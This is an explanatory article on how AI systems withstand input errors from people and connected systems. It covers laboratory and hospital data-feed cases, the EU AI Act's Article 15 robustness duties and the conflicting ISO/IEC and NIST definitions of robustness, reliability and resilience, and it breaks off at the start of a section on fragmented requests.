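# How AI systems withstand errors from users and connected systems, and how technical standards define that ability

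## What does it mean for an AI system to be resilient to errors from people and other systems?

An AI system in use takes its input from people and from other software, and some of that input is wrong. People mistype numbers, leave fields empty or misunderstand what a form asks for. Connected systems send data that is stale or incomplete, or that arrives in a format somebody changed last week. A system is resilient to such errors if it goes on providing what its users need while they occur, and recovers afterwards. (Technical standards word this in several ways, and the wordings do not all agree.)

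The European Union also makes resilience a legal duty. The AI Act of 2024 applies most of its obligations to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, education and policing. Article 15(4) requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, and the Act leaves the detail to technical standards. According to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for the other.

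### From a wrong unit to a wrong decision

A case from a Chinese hospital laboratory is a good example, although no AI was involved. *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman 38 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, whose doctor wanted to know how much protein she was losing in her urine. The laboratory's analyser reported protein in milligrams per decilitre, but doctors there use grams per litre, so the laboratory's information system multiplied each result by 0.01. This sample held more protein than the analyser could measure, so the analyser added a warning letter to the result. The information system received "456.56F" and did not convert it. A staff member, who may have thought the letter was a data-transfer error, deleted it and released the result as 456.56 grams per litre, about a hundred times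 too high. For the 1.2 litres of urine collected, that meant a loss of more than half a kilogram of protein in a day, against a normal limit of 0.15 grams. An earlier spot sample had shown 2.84 grams per litre, and the doctor saw that the new figure did not fit the patient and contacted the laboratory. A later run at a stronger dilution gave 5.30 grams per litre.

Suppose a program called a risk model receives the laboratory value instead of the doctor and returns the probability of a dangerous complication. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the usual terms for what can go wrong. A *failure* is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or presumed cause of the error. Here, the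 mislabelled 456.56 is an external fault. The error is the stored value and everything the model computes from it. A failure occurs only when a wrong risk score reaches a midwife or sets off an alarm.

Many errors never cause a failure, because something overwrites the bad value or no later step needs it. Faults can also lie dormant. The conversion routine could not handle a letter, but this did no harm as long as every result stayed within the analyser's range. Avižienis and colleagues add that an external fault usually needs an internal weakness like this one to do damage.

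Whether something counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Releasing the report was a failure of the laboratory, and the same report is a fault for a risk model downstream. It was still only an error for the hospital as a whole, and a doctor caught it.

### The model and the system around it

It is easy to define an AI system too narrowly by including only the model. The *model* is the trained part, a function that turns input numbers, words, or pixels into an output. The *system* also includes the software that fetches and converts the data, the screen or alarm that delivers the result, and, under a broad definition, the people who act on it.

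LKS-CHART's *The NA bug* (2022), by the data team at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, describes an error that arose outside the model. In November 2019 the team was ready to run CHARTwatch, its early-warning system for ward patients, on live data without yet showing the output to staff. A monitoring dashboard then showed no sodium tests for any patient, which was implausible because sodium is part of routine blood work. The team's programming language writes missing data as NA, and the import step had treated "Na", the chemical symbol for sodium, as missing data and discarded the values. The fix took one line of code. Development had used only historical extracts of the data, and the bug came to light only with the live connection.

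### What machine learning changes

The conversion routine in the Chinese laboratory was specified to multiply by 0.01, so anyone could check its output. Risk models are trained on examples because nobody can write down the correct score for every possible patient. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that safety requirements for machines with learned parts rarely come as a complete formal specification, so engineers have to piece them together from regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unwritten expectations. Training data fill in what the requirements leave out, but wrong inputs are likely to fall where those data are sparse. Even real emergencies can be poorly represented. In Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), models that predict deaths in hospital failed to recognise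 66 per cent of the injuries in test cases that researchers had built with doctors' guidance.

A model also tends to return an answer, often a confident one, whether or not the input makes sense. For example, a logistic regression, the simplest kind of risk model, adds up weighted inputs to get a score *z* and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose, with invented weights, that each gram of protein per litre adds 0.1 to the score and the patient's other inputs add up to −3. At 5.30 grams per litre, *z* is −2.47 and the risk is about 8 per cent. At 456.56, *z* is about 42.7 and the risk is indistinguishable from 100 per cent. The second reading is impossible, because nobody loses half a kilogram of protein a day, but the formula does not check for that.

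Neural networks are more complicated but have the same problem. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high-confidence predictions for inputs far from anything in their training data. Such a network applies a different linear function in each region of its input space. Far enough in any one direction, only one of these functions applies, and its scores typically keep growing with distance, as *z* did above. However, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a network with a suitable extra class, a kind of "none of these", cannot become arbitrarily confident far from its data.

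Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested something close to the wrong-unit case in *Trust Issues*. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of a patient's data, then multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the whole test set to see whether the models' uncertainty would reveal the corrupted records. With most methods, uncertainty fell as the corruption grew, so it separated corrupted records from normal ones worse than chance. Four methods did better, but two of them only model what normal input looks like and do not predict deaths, and one of the other two was by far the worst in the study at predicting them. When the researchers left whole groups of patients out of training and presented them later, every method failed to flag these patients as unfamiliar, except when the group was newborns.

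Language models face a similar problem when a user's question makes no sense. Arena, a site that compares such models, tested 88 model configurations from early 2026 on 100 nonsensical questions that used real technical terms. The share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2 to 91 per cent across the configurations. Three language models graded the answers, and one of them was also the top scorer, so the exact ranking may be unreliable, but that can hardly explain such a wide spread.

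Finally, a system that includes a learned model can fail even when every part works as intended. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes this point from the study of industrial disasters and applies it to AI. One of its examples is a model that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra care. The model predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because Black patients spend less on care than others with equivalent conditions, it underestimated how ill they were, even though no input was corrupt and no component broke. The paper therefore classes robustness to disturbed inputs as a property of a component, which is necessary but does not establish that the whole system is safe. That seems right, and it limits what testing the model alone can prove about compliance with Article 15, which applies to *systems*.

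### Article 15(4), sentence by sentence

The first of four sentences in the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". The Act does not define errors, faults or inconsistencies, and nothing suggests that its drafters meant the engineers' distinction between fault and error. An inconsistency could be two values that cannot both be true, such as 2.84 and 456.56 grams per litre from one patient within a short time. These problems may arise inside the system or in its environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". "Natural person" is the legal term for a human being. In the laboratory case, a person deleted a letter and a program skipped a conversion. The maker of a risk model cannot disregard such errors merely because they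 occur outside its own product.

*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft that said only "shall be resilient", which no system could fully satisfy. The final wording, "as resilient as possible", is softer, but taken literally it sets no limit on cost. Article 15(1) asks only for an "appropriate level" of robustness, a mismatch that *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out. Recital 74 ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the acknowledged state of the art, which probably makes it easier to apply. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) notes that the article contains no metrics or thresholds, and that a provider must first decide which aspect of performance has to stay stable and against which disturbances.

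The next sentence requires "technical and organisational measures". In the laboratory, a technical measure would have been an information system that rejected any result it could not convert. The laboratory already had an organisational measure, a written procedure instructing staff to dilute the sample further and measure again whenever the letter F appeared, but nobody followed it.

Under the Act, robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backups and fail-safe plans. Redundancy means having more than one way to provide the same function. It helps only if the second way does not have the same problem as the first, and a spare copy of the risk model would have received the same 456.56.

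A fail-safe plan is a prepared way to stop or move to a harmless state. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* describes it more fully as mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies appear or when it is working outside "predetermined boundaries". (Recitals explain a law and guide its interpretation, but do not bind by themselves.) Someone must set those boundaries beforehand, so a missing specification is a problem here too. Stopping is also not always safe. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* describes a hospital alert that depended on a numerical antibody result. In December 2023, part of the laboratory machine broke, and an outside laboratory took over and sent its results as scanned PDFs. Without a number to work on, the alert stopped firing. The team noticed from a daily report and processed 305 people by hand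 over about eight weeks. Without that report, the missing alerts would have looked the same as a run of patients who needed none.

Recital 75 is also broader than the article. It covers harmful behaviour resulting from "limitations" of the system or its surroundings, and it adds "unexpected situations" to the list, which is closer to the accidents Kroll and colleagues describe, where no part is broken. The harms it addresses are damage to safety and fundamental rights, for example through wrong decisions or biased outputs.

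The last sentence of Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs come back as input. Suppose a warning model flags a group of patients, doctors treat them at once, and most of them recover. If the model then learns from the new records, it may rate such patients as low-risk and stop flagging them. A model that no longer learns can also change the records it later receives. The wording of the last sentence doesn't cover that case, though the paragraph's opening sentence may.

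### Accidents and attacks

Article 15(5), by contrast, covers "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting the systems' weaknesses. It lists tampering with training data or ready-made model parts, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality. Recital 76, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, calls the people behind these attempts "malicious third parties". Nolte and colleagues accordingly read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 intentional ones.

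"Intentional" can describe the act or the harm. The laboratory worker deleted the letter F on purpose, but did not mean to cause harm. Avižienis and colleagues classify human faults by whether the person meant harm, and their non-malicious faults include deliberate breaches of procedure by people who do not realise the possible consequences. By that test the deletion was non-malicious and belongs under paragraph 4. The case of a nurse who records a patient's condition as worse than it is, to get a bed sooner, fits neither paragraph well.

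The same range check will stop a value a hundred times too high whether a clerk entered it by mistake or an intruder entered it deliberately. But an operator can estimate from its own records how often accidental errors occur, whereas an attacker searches for the input that does the most damage. Good test results against accidental errors are therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand attacks.

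### Who carries the duty, and what a standard adds

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) places the requirements and obligations for high-risk systems on "providers and deployers". A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. If a company sells the risk model and a hospital runs it, the company is the provider and must ensure that the product meets Article 15. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and, to the extent that it controls the input data, ensure that the data suit the system's purpose.

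Providers also have to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the system's intended purpose that can be expected from how people behave or how other systems interact with it. For example, staff might apply a model intended for adults to a fifteen-year-old because no other model is available. Such misuse does not require bad intent, and a provider cannot address it just by prohibiting it in the manual if people will predictably do it anyway.

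Providers will look mainly to standards to determine how much resilience is enough. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 help only with deciding whether a system is high-risk; guidance on complying with the obligations was still to follow, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards and work jointly on AI. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested in support of a particular law. Following it is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must accept that the product meets the legal requirements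 the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. An ISO/IEC standard does not create this presumption by itself, however widely engineers use it.

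## Do the standards agree on what robustness, reliability and resilience are?

The standards do not agree. The AI Act defines none of the three words, and at least six standards documents are in current use, some of which contradict each other.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called 22989, sets out the general vocabulary for AI. Other standards borrow from it, including a draft in the ISO/IEC series on testing neural networks. CEN approved the text unchanged as a European standard in June 2023, according to the British edition, BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), but this approval alone does not create a presumption of conformity.

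ISO/IEC 25010 and ISO/IEC 25059 are *quality models*, lists of characteristics that buyers and engineers use to specify and evaluate a product. ISO/IEC 25010 covers software and systems in general, and ISO/IEC 25059 adapts its list to AI and adds robustness. The software-architecture site arc42 reproduces the definition of robustness from ISO/IEC 25059.

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), or TS 5723, is a nine-page vocabulary compiled from older standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) relies on it in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, whose relevant chapter is *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The newest document, ISO/IEC 9837 of June 2026, covers the resilience of all kinds of engineered systems. Danish Standards' *Systems resilience concepts* (2026) is its Danish edition.

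| Document | Reliability | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Behaviour and results that are consistently as intended | Keeping the level of performance "under any circumstances" | Getting back into operation quickly after an incident |
| ISO/IEC 25010 (2023) | Performing specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period | No entry; the nearest is fault tolerance, operating as intended despite hardware or software faults | No entry; the nearest is recoverability, restoring data and the desired state after an interruption or failure |
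| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023), quoted by arc42 | As in 25010, with robustness added as a part | Ability to "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances" | No entry |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) | Performing as required, "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions" | Keeping the level of performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Keeping functions and structure through internal and external change, and degrading gracefully where necessary |
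| NIST (2023) | Quotes TS 5723 | Quotes TS 5723 | Withstanding unexpected events or changes; further down, returning to normal function after an unexpected adverse event |
| ISO/IEC 9837 (2026) | No entry | A means for a system to "function correctly" despite invalid inputs or a stressful environment | "ability to provide required capability in the face of adversity" |

TS 5723 has two entries each for reliability and resilience because it keeps several definitions for different domains. The table gives the definitions that NIST and ISO/IEC 9837 quote.

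### Separate properties, or parts of one another

In ISO/IEC 22989, robustness and resilience are separate properties, and time divides them. Robustness concerns what happens during a disturbance, and resilience what happens afterwards. Many researchers use the words in the same way. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) describes robustness as the insensitivity of some property to a perturbation, and notes that many scholars reserve resilience for the return to an earlier state. One of its examples is a power grid that counts as resilient if its blackouts are short. (A grid with frequent short blackouts could pass that test.)

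Under ISO/IEC 9837, robustness is one of several contributors to resilience. The top layer of the standard's three-layer framework contains the fundamental objectives: *avoiding* adversity by reducing exposure to it, *withstanding* it without losing capability, and *recovering* lost capability. The middle layer contains fourteen "means objectives", including robustness, anticipation, graceful degradation and service continuity. The bottom layer contains 44 techniques, such as redundancy, anomaly detection, fault tolerance, moving to a safe state, and keeping a human in the loop. One technique can serve several objectives. For example, a second route for laboratory results is a form of redundancy that supports service continuity, which in turn supports the objective of withstanding adversity. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) similarly treats robustness as one of four dimensions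 of resilience, alongside adaptability, survivability and recoverability.

ISO/IEC's draft standard *Systems resilience concepts* (2024) includes a short history of the term that helps explain the disagreement. Resilience first meant recovering from a disruption. Engineers then widened the term to include withstanding a disruption and, most recently, avoiding one. ISO/IEC 22989 uses the oldest meaning, and ISO/IEC 9837 covers all three.

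The drafters changed little before publication. The definition of robustness is word for word the same, and resilience went from "when faced with adversity" to "in the face of adversity". The change to error recovery matters more to people who run systems. The draft defined it as *automatic* detection, control and correction of an internal discrepancy, and the published edition drops "automatic", so a recovery in which a technician restarts the import by hand now qualifies.

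The two standards also come from different subcommittees of the same joint committee. Subcommittee 42, which works on AI, wrote ISO/IEC 22989, and subcommittee 7, which works on software and systems engineering, wrote ISO/IEC 9837. Subcommittee 7 could draw on earlier work in its own field. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of an online handbook of systems engineering, quotes a 2010 ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of robustness that is almost the same as the one in 9837. The main difference is that the 2010 definition describes robustness as a *degree*, which can be measured, while 9837 describes it as a *means*.

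The quality models instead make robustness a part of reliability. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), which explains how to apply ISO/IEC 25059, lists five parts of reliability: maturity (roughly, how rarely the system has faults in normal use), availability, fault tolerance, recoverability and robustness. Taken literally, robustness includes fault tolerance, because a system that stays correct under any circumstances also stays correct when a component fails. It is probably most sensible to read fault tolerance as concerning defects in the system's own hardware and software, and robustness as concerning its inputs and surroundings.

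This model places *user error protection*, the ability of a product to keep people from making operating errors, under usability, beside learnability and accessibility, rather than under reliability. The guidance has more than a page on robustness, but for user error protection, fault tolerance and recoverability it only refers the reader to measures in a general software standard from 2016. The placement matters for Article 15(4), which names errors from "natural persons" and from "other systems" together. A provider that worked through only the reliability branch would cover most errors from other systems but miss much of the error that comes from people.

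NIST splits the words differently again. It puts robustness under the heading "valid and reliable" and resilience under "secure and resilient". Under the second heading, it lists adversarial examples, poisoned training data and the theft of models as common concerns. A reader looking for help with a stale data feed would be unlikely to look there, although NIST's definition of resilience covers unexpected events of any kind. NIST is revising the framework, so the placement may change. NIST's glossary of computer security terms also has about ten definitions of resilience from various US government publications, one of which covers only systems under attack.

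The AI Act does not consistently distinguish robustness from resilience. Recital 75 calls technical robustness a key requirement and explains it by saying that systems should be *resilient* to harmful or undesirable behaviour. Article 15(4) also begins with resilience to errors, then describes how a provider may achieve *robustness*. Article 15(5) uses "resilient" for attacks. Recital 27 comes closest to a distinction, using robustness for problems and resilience for attempts at unlawful use, but Article 15(4) does not follow it. Robustness was the established word in European policy before the Act. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) notes that the Commission's 2019 expert group required trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust.

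The word "resilient" in Article 15(4) is therefore weak evidence of what the legislators wanted. It does not show that they wanted fast recovery, even though ISO/IEC 22989 defines resilience that way. The article's content is closer to ISO/IEC 9837, since backups help a system withstand a fault and fail-safe plans limit the damage when it cannot. In the Act, however, these measures are ways to achieve robustness, which in ISO/IEC 9837 is itself a way to achieve resilience.

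### One incident under six definitions

Suppose a hospital's early-warning system scores every ward patient every five minutes, using live laboratory results. At 14:00 the laboratory feed fails. The system detects the failure, withdraws its scores and displays a message telling nurses to rely on their own observations. When the feed returns at 14:10, the system checks the new data and resumes scoring, having given no patient a wrong score.

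ISO/IEC 22989 defines performance only as a "measurable result", so whether the system was robust depends on which result is measured. The share of patients with a current score fell to zero for ten minutes, so by that measure the system was not robust, but the share of issued scores that were right never fell. ISO/IEC 25059 avoids the word "performance" because, as arc42 explains, software engineers use it for speed and efficiency. It uses "functional correctness" instead, but that term has the same problem, because a system that stops returning results has not returned any incorrect ones.

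Under TS 5723, robustness also depends on whether a lost feed is one of the "variety of circumstances" intended. NIST quotes that definition and adds in its commentary that a robust system should minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. A controlled stop does well against that requirement, and it also meets the ISO/IEC 9837 definition if the designers specified stopping as the correct response to missing input.

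The AI Act is even more favourable to the stop, because withdrawing the scores was a fail-safe plan, which under the Act is a way of providing robustness. On one reading of ISO/IEC 22989, the same stop was a loss of robustness. A provider that tested only for uninterrupted output could therefore fail a system for doing what the Act recommends.

Reliability depends on the specification. Under TS 5723, a reliable system performs as required, without failure. A system that stops when the feed is down has not failed if the specification calls for stopping, but it has failed at least once if the specification requires a score every five minutes regardless. Under ISO/IEC 25010, the provider can also specify a working feed as a condition of operation, and then the ten minutes do not count. ISO/IEC 22989 requires only consistent intended behaviour, so a system that stops in the same way every time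 the feed fails is reliable, even if the feed fails daily.

*Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) argues that reliability is binary, in that a system either avoids failure or does not, and that it cannot distinguish a good recovery from a bad one. This is a fair description of the definition alone, but the quality models also count availability, which is a graded measure, as part of reliability. A ten-minute outage with no other interruption gives an availability of 99.3 per cent over a day and 99.98 per cent over a 30-day month.

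*Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* uses the word "reliability" for almost exactly this incident. It describes a property that is very sensitive to perturbations, and therefore not robust, but quickly returns to its original state through fail-safe mechanisms. It calls this high reliability, whereas under ISO/IEC 22989 it would be resilience.

The system counts as resilient under most of the definitions. ISO/IEC 22989 requires a quick return to operation, and ten minutes is probably quick for a ward, though it would not be for a car. The system also fits NIST's second sense, returning to normal function. Whether it meets the TS 5723 definition is less clear, because the scoring function did not continue through the change. The handover to the nurses could be called graceful degradation, but only if the nurses count as part of the system.

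Under ISO/IEC 9837, whether the hospital's system was resilient depends on what it was required to provide under adversity, which a note to the definition says can differ from what it must provide normally. If the hospital required that, without a feed, the system show no outdated score, alert staff within a minute and resume within five minutes of the feed's return, then the system provided the required capability throughout and was resilient. If the hospital wrote down no separate requirement for such periods, the answer is less certain. The ISO/IEC draft equates resilience with achieving *one or more* of avoiding, withstanding and recovering, and the published standard adds that recovery can be smaller than the loss. On those terms, a system that went down for a week and then regained half its functions would have achieved something that counts as resilience. The standard sets no minimum,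 so the minimum has to come from the required capability, and the draft advises project planners to define an acceptable recovery time and a minimum acceptable capability.

*Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* uses such minimums to define its terms. It sets two levels of performance, the intended level and a lower, minimum required level. A system is *survivable* if it drops below the intended level but stays above the minimum, and then returns. It is *recoverable* if it drops below the minimum and then returns. If the minimum is one current score per patient, the warning system was recoverable but not survivable.

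The choice of definition can affect design. Suppose the system had kept scoring for those ten minutes with the last results it had. For most patients a result ten minutes old makes no difference, so measured performance would hardly change, and the system would look more robust under ISO/IEC 22989 than the one that stopped. But the delay would matter for the patient whose critical result should have arrived at 14:03. Whether the system should stop or continue depends on how the harm from a missing score compares with the harm from a wrong one, which differs between a ward full of nurses and an unattended monitor. None of the definitions can settle that, but those that reward continuity give designers a reason to keep the system running.

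### "Under any circumstances"

Taken literally, the definitions of robustness in ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 25059 require a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. No hospital system keeps its level of performance when the building loses power and the batteries run out. Learned models also face a mathematical limit. A classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time would be right only 5 per cent of the time under conditions that reversed every correct answer. Such conditions are artificial, but the definitions do not exclude them, and they can be constructed for any classifier that does better than chance. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, cites the "no free lunch" theorems to argue more generally that every model's performance drops under some conditions of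 use.

TS 5723 uses the phrase "a variety of circumstances" instead. ISO published it in the same week of July 2022 as ISO/IEC 22989, and the same joint committee is responsible for both. The weaker phrase has the opposite problem, because almost any system keeps its performance under *some* variety of circumstances. Testers can't use either wording until somebody lists the circumstances that count.

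The ISO/IEC guidance on evaluating AI quality supplies a framework for such a list, and in doing so it quietly gives up on "any". It recommends measuring robustness under *normal operational conditions* within a bounded domain. Clearly defined attributes should set the bounds, the domain should be large enough for the system to do its task, and the training data should represent the data expected in use. For the warning system, the attributes might include the patients' ages, the laboratory tests and their units, and the oldest result the system may use. Testers then check that their data cover this domain and build scenarios or simulations for the rest. (The methods themselves are the subject of a separate ISO/IEC series, 24029.)

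The guidance also says that an AI system should endure "long-tail, black swan and abnormal events", meaning rare cases, surprises with large effects and anything else outside the normal range. Evaluators should stress-test the system, find its breaking points and decide whether it is robust enough for future needs. This is good advice, and it is compatible with the earlier guidance even though it partly reverses it. The system should perform at its usual level inside the domain. Nobody can promise that level outside the domain, but the system can still fail in a way that people have planned for.

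One of the plans is a backup workflow, such as a queue of cases for a person to handle or a simpler statistical model. The guidance suggests calibrating the model's confidence score on test data, then using it to decide when to switch to the backup. The score is less reliable for corrupted input, given the misplaced confidence that Ulmer and colleagues observed, and calibrating it on clean test data gives no reason to expect it to be more reliable there. Separate checks on units, ranges and the age of the data do not depend on the model's confidence.

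A bounded domain can also be abused, because robustness is easier to achieve in a narrower domain. A provider could declare that its system works only with complete, current and correctly formatted data, and then report excellent robustness, having excluded the errors that hospitals actually experience. The AI Act leaves little room for this, because Article 15(4) also covers errors from a system's surroundings. The provider therefore has to plan for a feed that drops out for ten minutes, either by keeping up performance or by specifying what should happen instead. It does not have to plan for nuclear war, but the cases in between are hard to decide, such as a two-day failure that happens once in twenty years.

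### Robustness as a relation with four parts

Freiesleben and Grote explain why a bare claim such as "this model is robust" is incomplete. In their account, robustness relates one thing to another. The *target* is what should stay stable, and the *modifier* is what changes. The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. A target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. In symbols, for every value *m* in the domain *D*:

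*d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ *α*

Here *T* is the target, *M* the modifier, *α* the tolerance and *d* a measure of distance. The expression do(*M* = *m*) comes from the theory of causation and means that somebody sets the modifier to *m*, as in an experiment, instead of observing cases in which it had that value. In hospital data, for example, results may be late mostly at night, when the patients on the ward and the staffing also differ, so comparing late records with punctual ones would mix the effect of the delay with the effects of those differences. Artificially delaying the same records isolates the effect of the delay.

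In an example with invented numbers, the target is the share of deteriorating patients that the warning system flags, and the modifier is the age of the laboratory results. The domain is zero to fifteen minutes, and the tolerance is two percentage points. If the system flags 80 per cent with fresh results and at least 79 per cent with results up to fifteen minutes old, it is robust in this respect. If the domain is extended to six hours and the share falls to 70 per cent with six-hour-old results, the same system is not robust over the larger domain.

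A system is not robust if it fails at even one value of *m* in the domain, however rare that value is. Freiesleben and Grote use this to distinguish robustness from uncertainty estimation, which gives more weight to likely scenarios. A six-hour delay that happens once in ten years hardly affects the system's expected performance, but for robustness it counts as much as any other case in the domain. This suits safety work, where a rare case may kill somebody, but it also makes the limits of the domain very important. Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user and the context. That is reasonable as philosophy, but for a high-risk product the choice needs a justification that an outsider can check.

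Their definition also measures robustness relative to the system's original performance. By this definition, a model that flags no deteriorating patients at all is perfectly robust to late results, because its performance cannot fall. Freiesleben and Grote accept this, and argue that analysing robustness is meaningful only once a model works well enough under its original conditions. The AI Act separately requires accuracy in the same article as robustness, so a stable but useless model would not comply.

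The account has no explicit place for recovery, but it can include recovery's effects because the target can be anything measurable, including a quantity that covers a long period. Suppose the target is monthly availability, the modifier is the length of a feed outage, the domain is outages of up to ten minutes, and the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points. The ten-minute stop lowered monthly availability by 0.02 percentage points, so the system was robust. Measured minute by minute, the same stop was a complete loss of service. Fast recovery keeps the monthly figure stable, so resilience in the sense of ISO/IEC 22989 becomes a cause of robustness once the period is long enough. Part of the disagreement between the standards is therefore about the measurement period.

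A provider can therefore prevent most of the confusion this disagreement causes by describing the system's behaviour instead of relying on one word. "The system is robust to missing data" could have any of the meanings above. A statement that avoids this ambiguity is "If laboratory results are up to fifteen minutes late, the share of deteriorating patients flagged falls by no more than two points; beyond that, the system withdraws its scores, alerts staff within a minute and resumes within five minutes of the feed's return." It also covers the most useful meanings of the three words. Robustness is keeping performance acceptable while a disturbance is present, and resilience is continuing to provide what users need when something goes wrong and recovering afterwards. Reliability is doing all this consistently, over a stated time and under stated conditions.

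A common vocabulary seems unlikely soon. A draft standard, ISO/IEC 25000-2, would gather the terms of the quality-model family in one document, but ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 9837 are outside that family. Until somebody reconciles the definitions, a contract or technical file that uses "robustness", "reliability" or "resilience" should name the standard whose definition it adopts.

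## How do users' mistakes cause AI systems to fail?

Users can make four kinds of mistakes. They can mistype a value or leave one out. They can make an incomplete request or change it halfway through. They can use a system outside its domain of use, which is the range of inputs and conditions its makers designed it for. They can also misread the output or trust it too much. The kind of mistake determines what could have caught it. A form can reject an empty field, for example, but it can't stop a doctor from believing a wrong answer. "Mistake" is too strong a word for some of this behavior, such as explaining a problem bit by bit, which is how people normally talk.

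### Typos, units and empty fields

Suppose a dosing program asks for a patient's weight in kilograms, and a nurse enters 154, the weight in pounds. The patient weighs 70 kilograms, so a dose proportional to weight would be 2.2 times the correct amount. A range check would have stopped an entry of 456.56 grams of protein per litre, but it would not stop this one, because some adults weigh 154 kilograms.

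An empty field can be harder to notice. A model's formula needs a number for every input, so the software often fills the gap with a typical value. The risk model with the invented weights gives a risk of about 8 per cent for a patient with 5.30 grams of protein per litre. If the protein result is missing and the software substitutes a healthy value of 0.1, the model gives 5 per cent. Unless the screen marks the substitution, the midwife can't tell that the lower figure is based on an assumed value.

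Typos matter mostly for language models, which take in text as *tokens*, chunks that are often shorter than a word. A misspelt word usually breaks into different tokens from the correct one, so the model computes from different numbers. It can often still recover the meaning. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether typos change the medical advice these models give.

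Researchers took 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, and altered each in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. These included typos, extra spaces, all lower case, and a more dramatic or "colourful" tone. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and a model specialised in medicine each answered every version three times. The smaller Llama model then labelled each answer by whether it recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or referral. Language models can answer the same text differently each time, so the researchers subtracted that variation.

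Typos made the advice on managing at home change 7.0 percentage points more often than it did with unaltered text. Colourful language had the largest effect, at 12.9 points. Changed advice isn't necessarily wrong. It is more worrying when a model wrongly switches to telling a patient who needs care to manage at home. The rate of this error rose by 1.8 points with typos, 3.1 with extra spaces, 4.6 with lower case and 5.9 with colourful language. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so the models presumably made fewer errors in the other direction.

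A separate test on 1,333 exam-style cases is weak evidence about the effect of typos in particular. Typos lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points, but every other alteration lowered it by a similar amount, including swapping the patient's gender (7.7 points) and using capital letters (8.0 points). Such similar losses suggest that part of the drop came from something the altered versions had in common, perhaps how the researchers ran the test.

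A year later, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added ten physicians for comparison, but varied only gender and tone, not spelling. On the original cases, GPT-4o did about as well as the physicians (91.7 against 90.5 per cent correct). In cases where the rewriting left the physicians' majority verdict unchanged, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8. MedGemma's fell by only 1.3 points, so a model need not be this sensitive to wording. Unlike in the earlier study, altered messages often led the models to recommend more unnecessary care rather than less care.

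These are all older models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer ones on triage questions, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They got 70.1 per cent right when the question read like a patient's message, and 63.6 per cent when it was a structured summary that required a single-letter answer. Everyday language by itself therefore doesn't seem to hurt newer models much. Whether typos still change their advice is an open question.

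### Requests that arrive in pieces, or change

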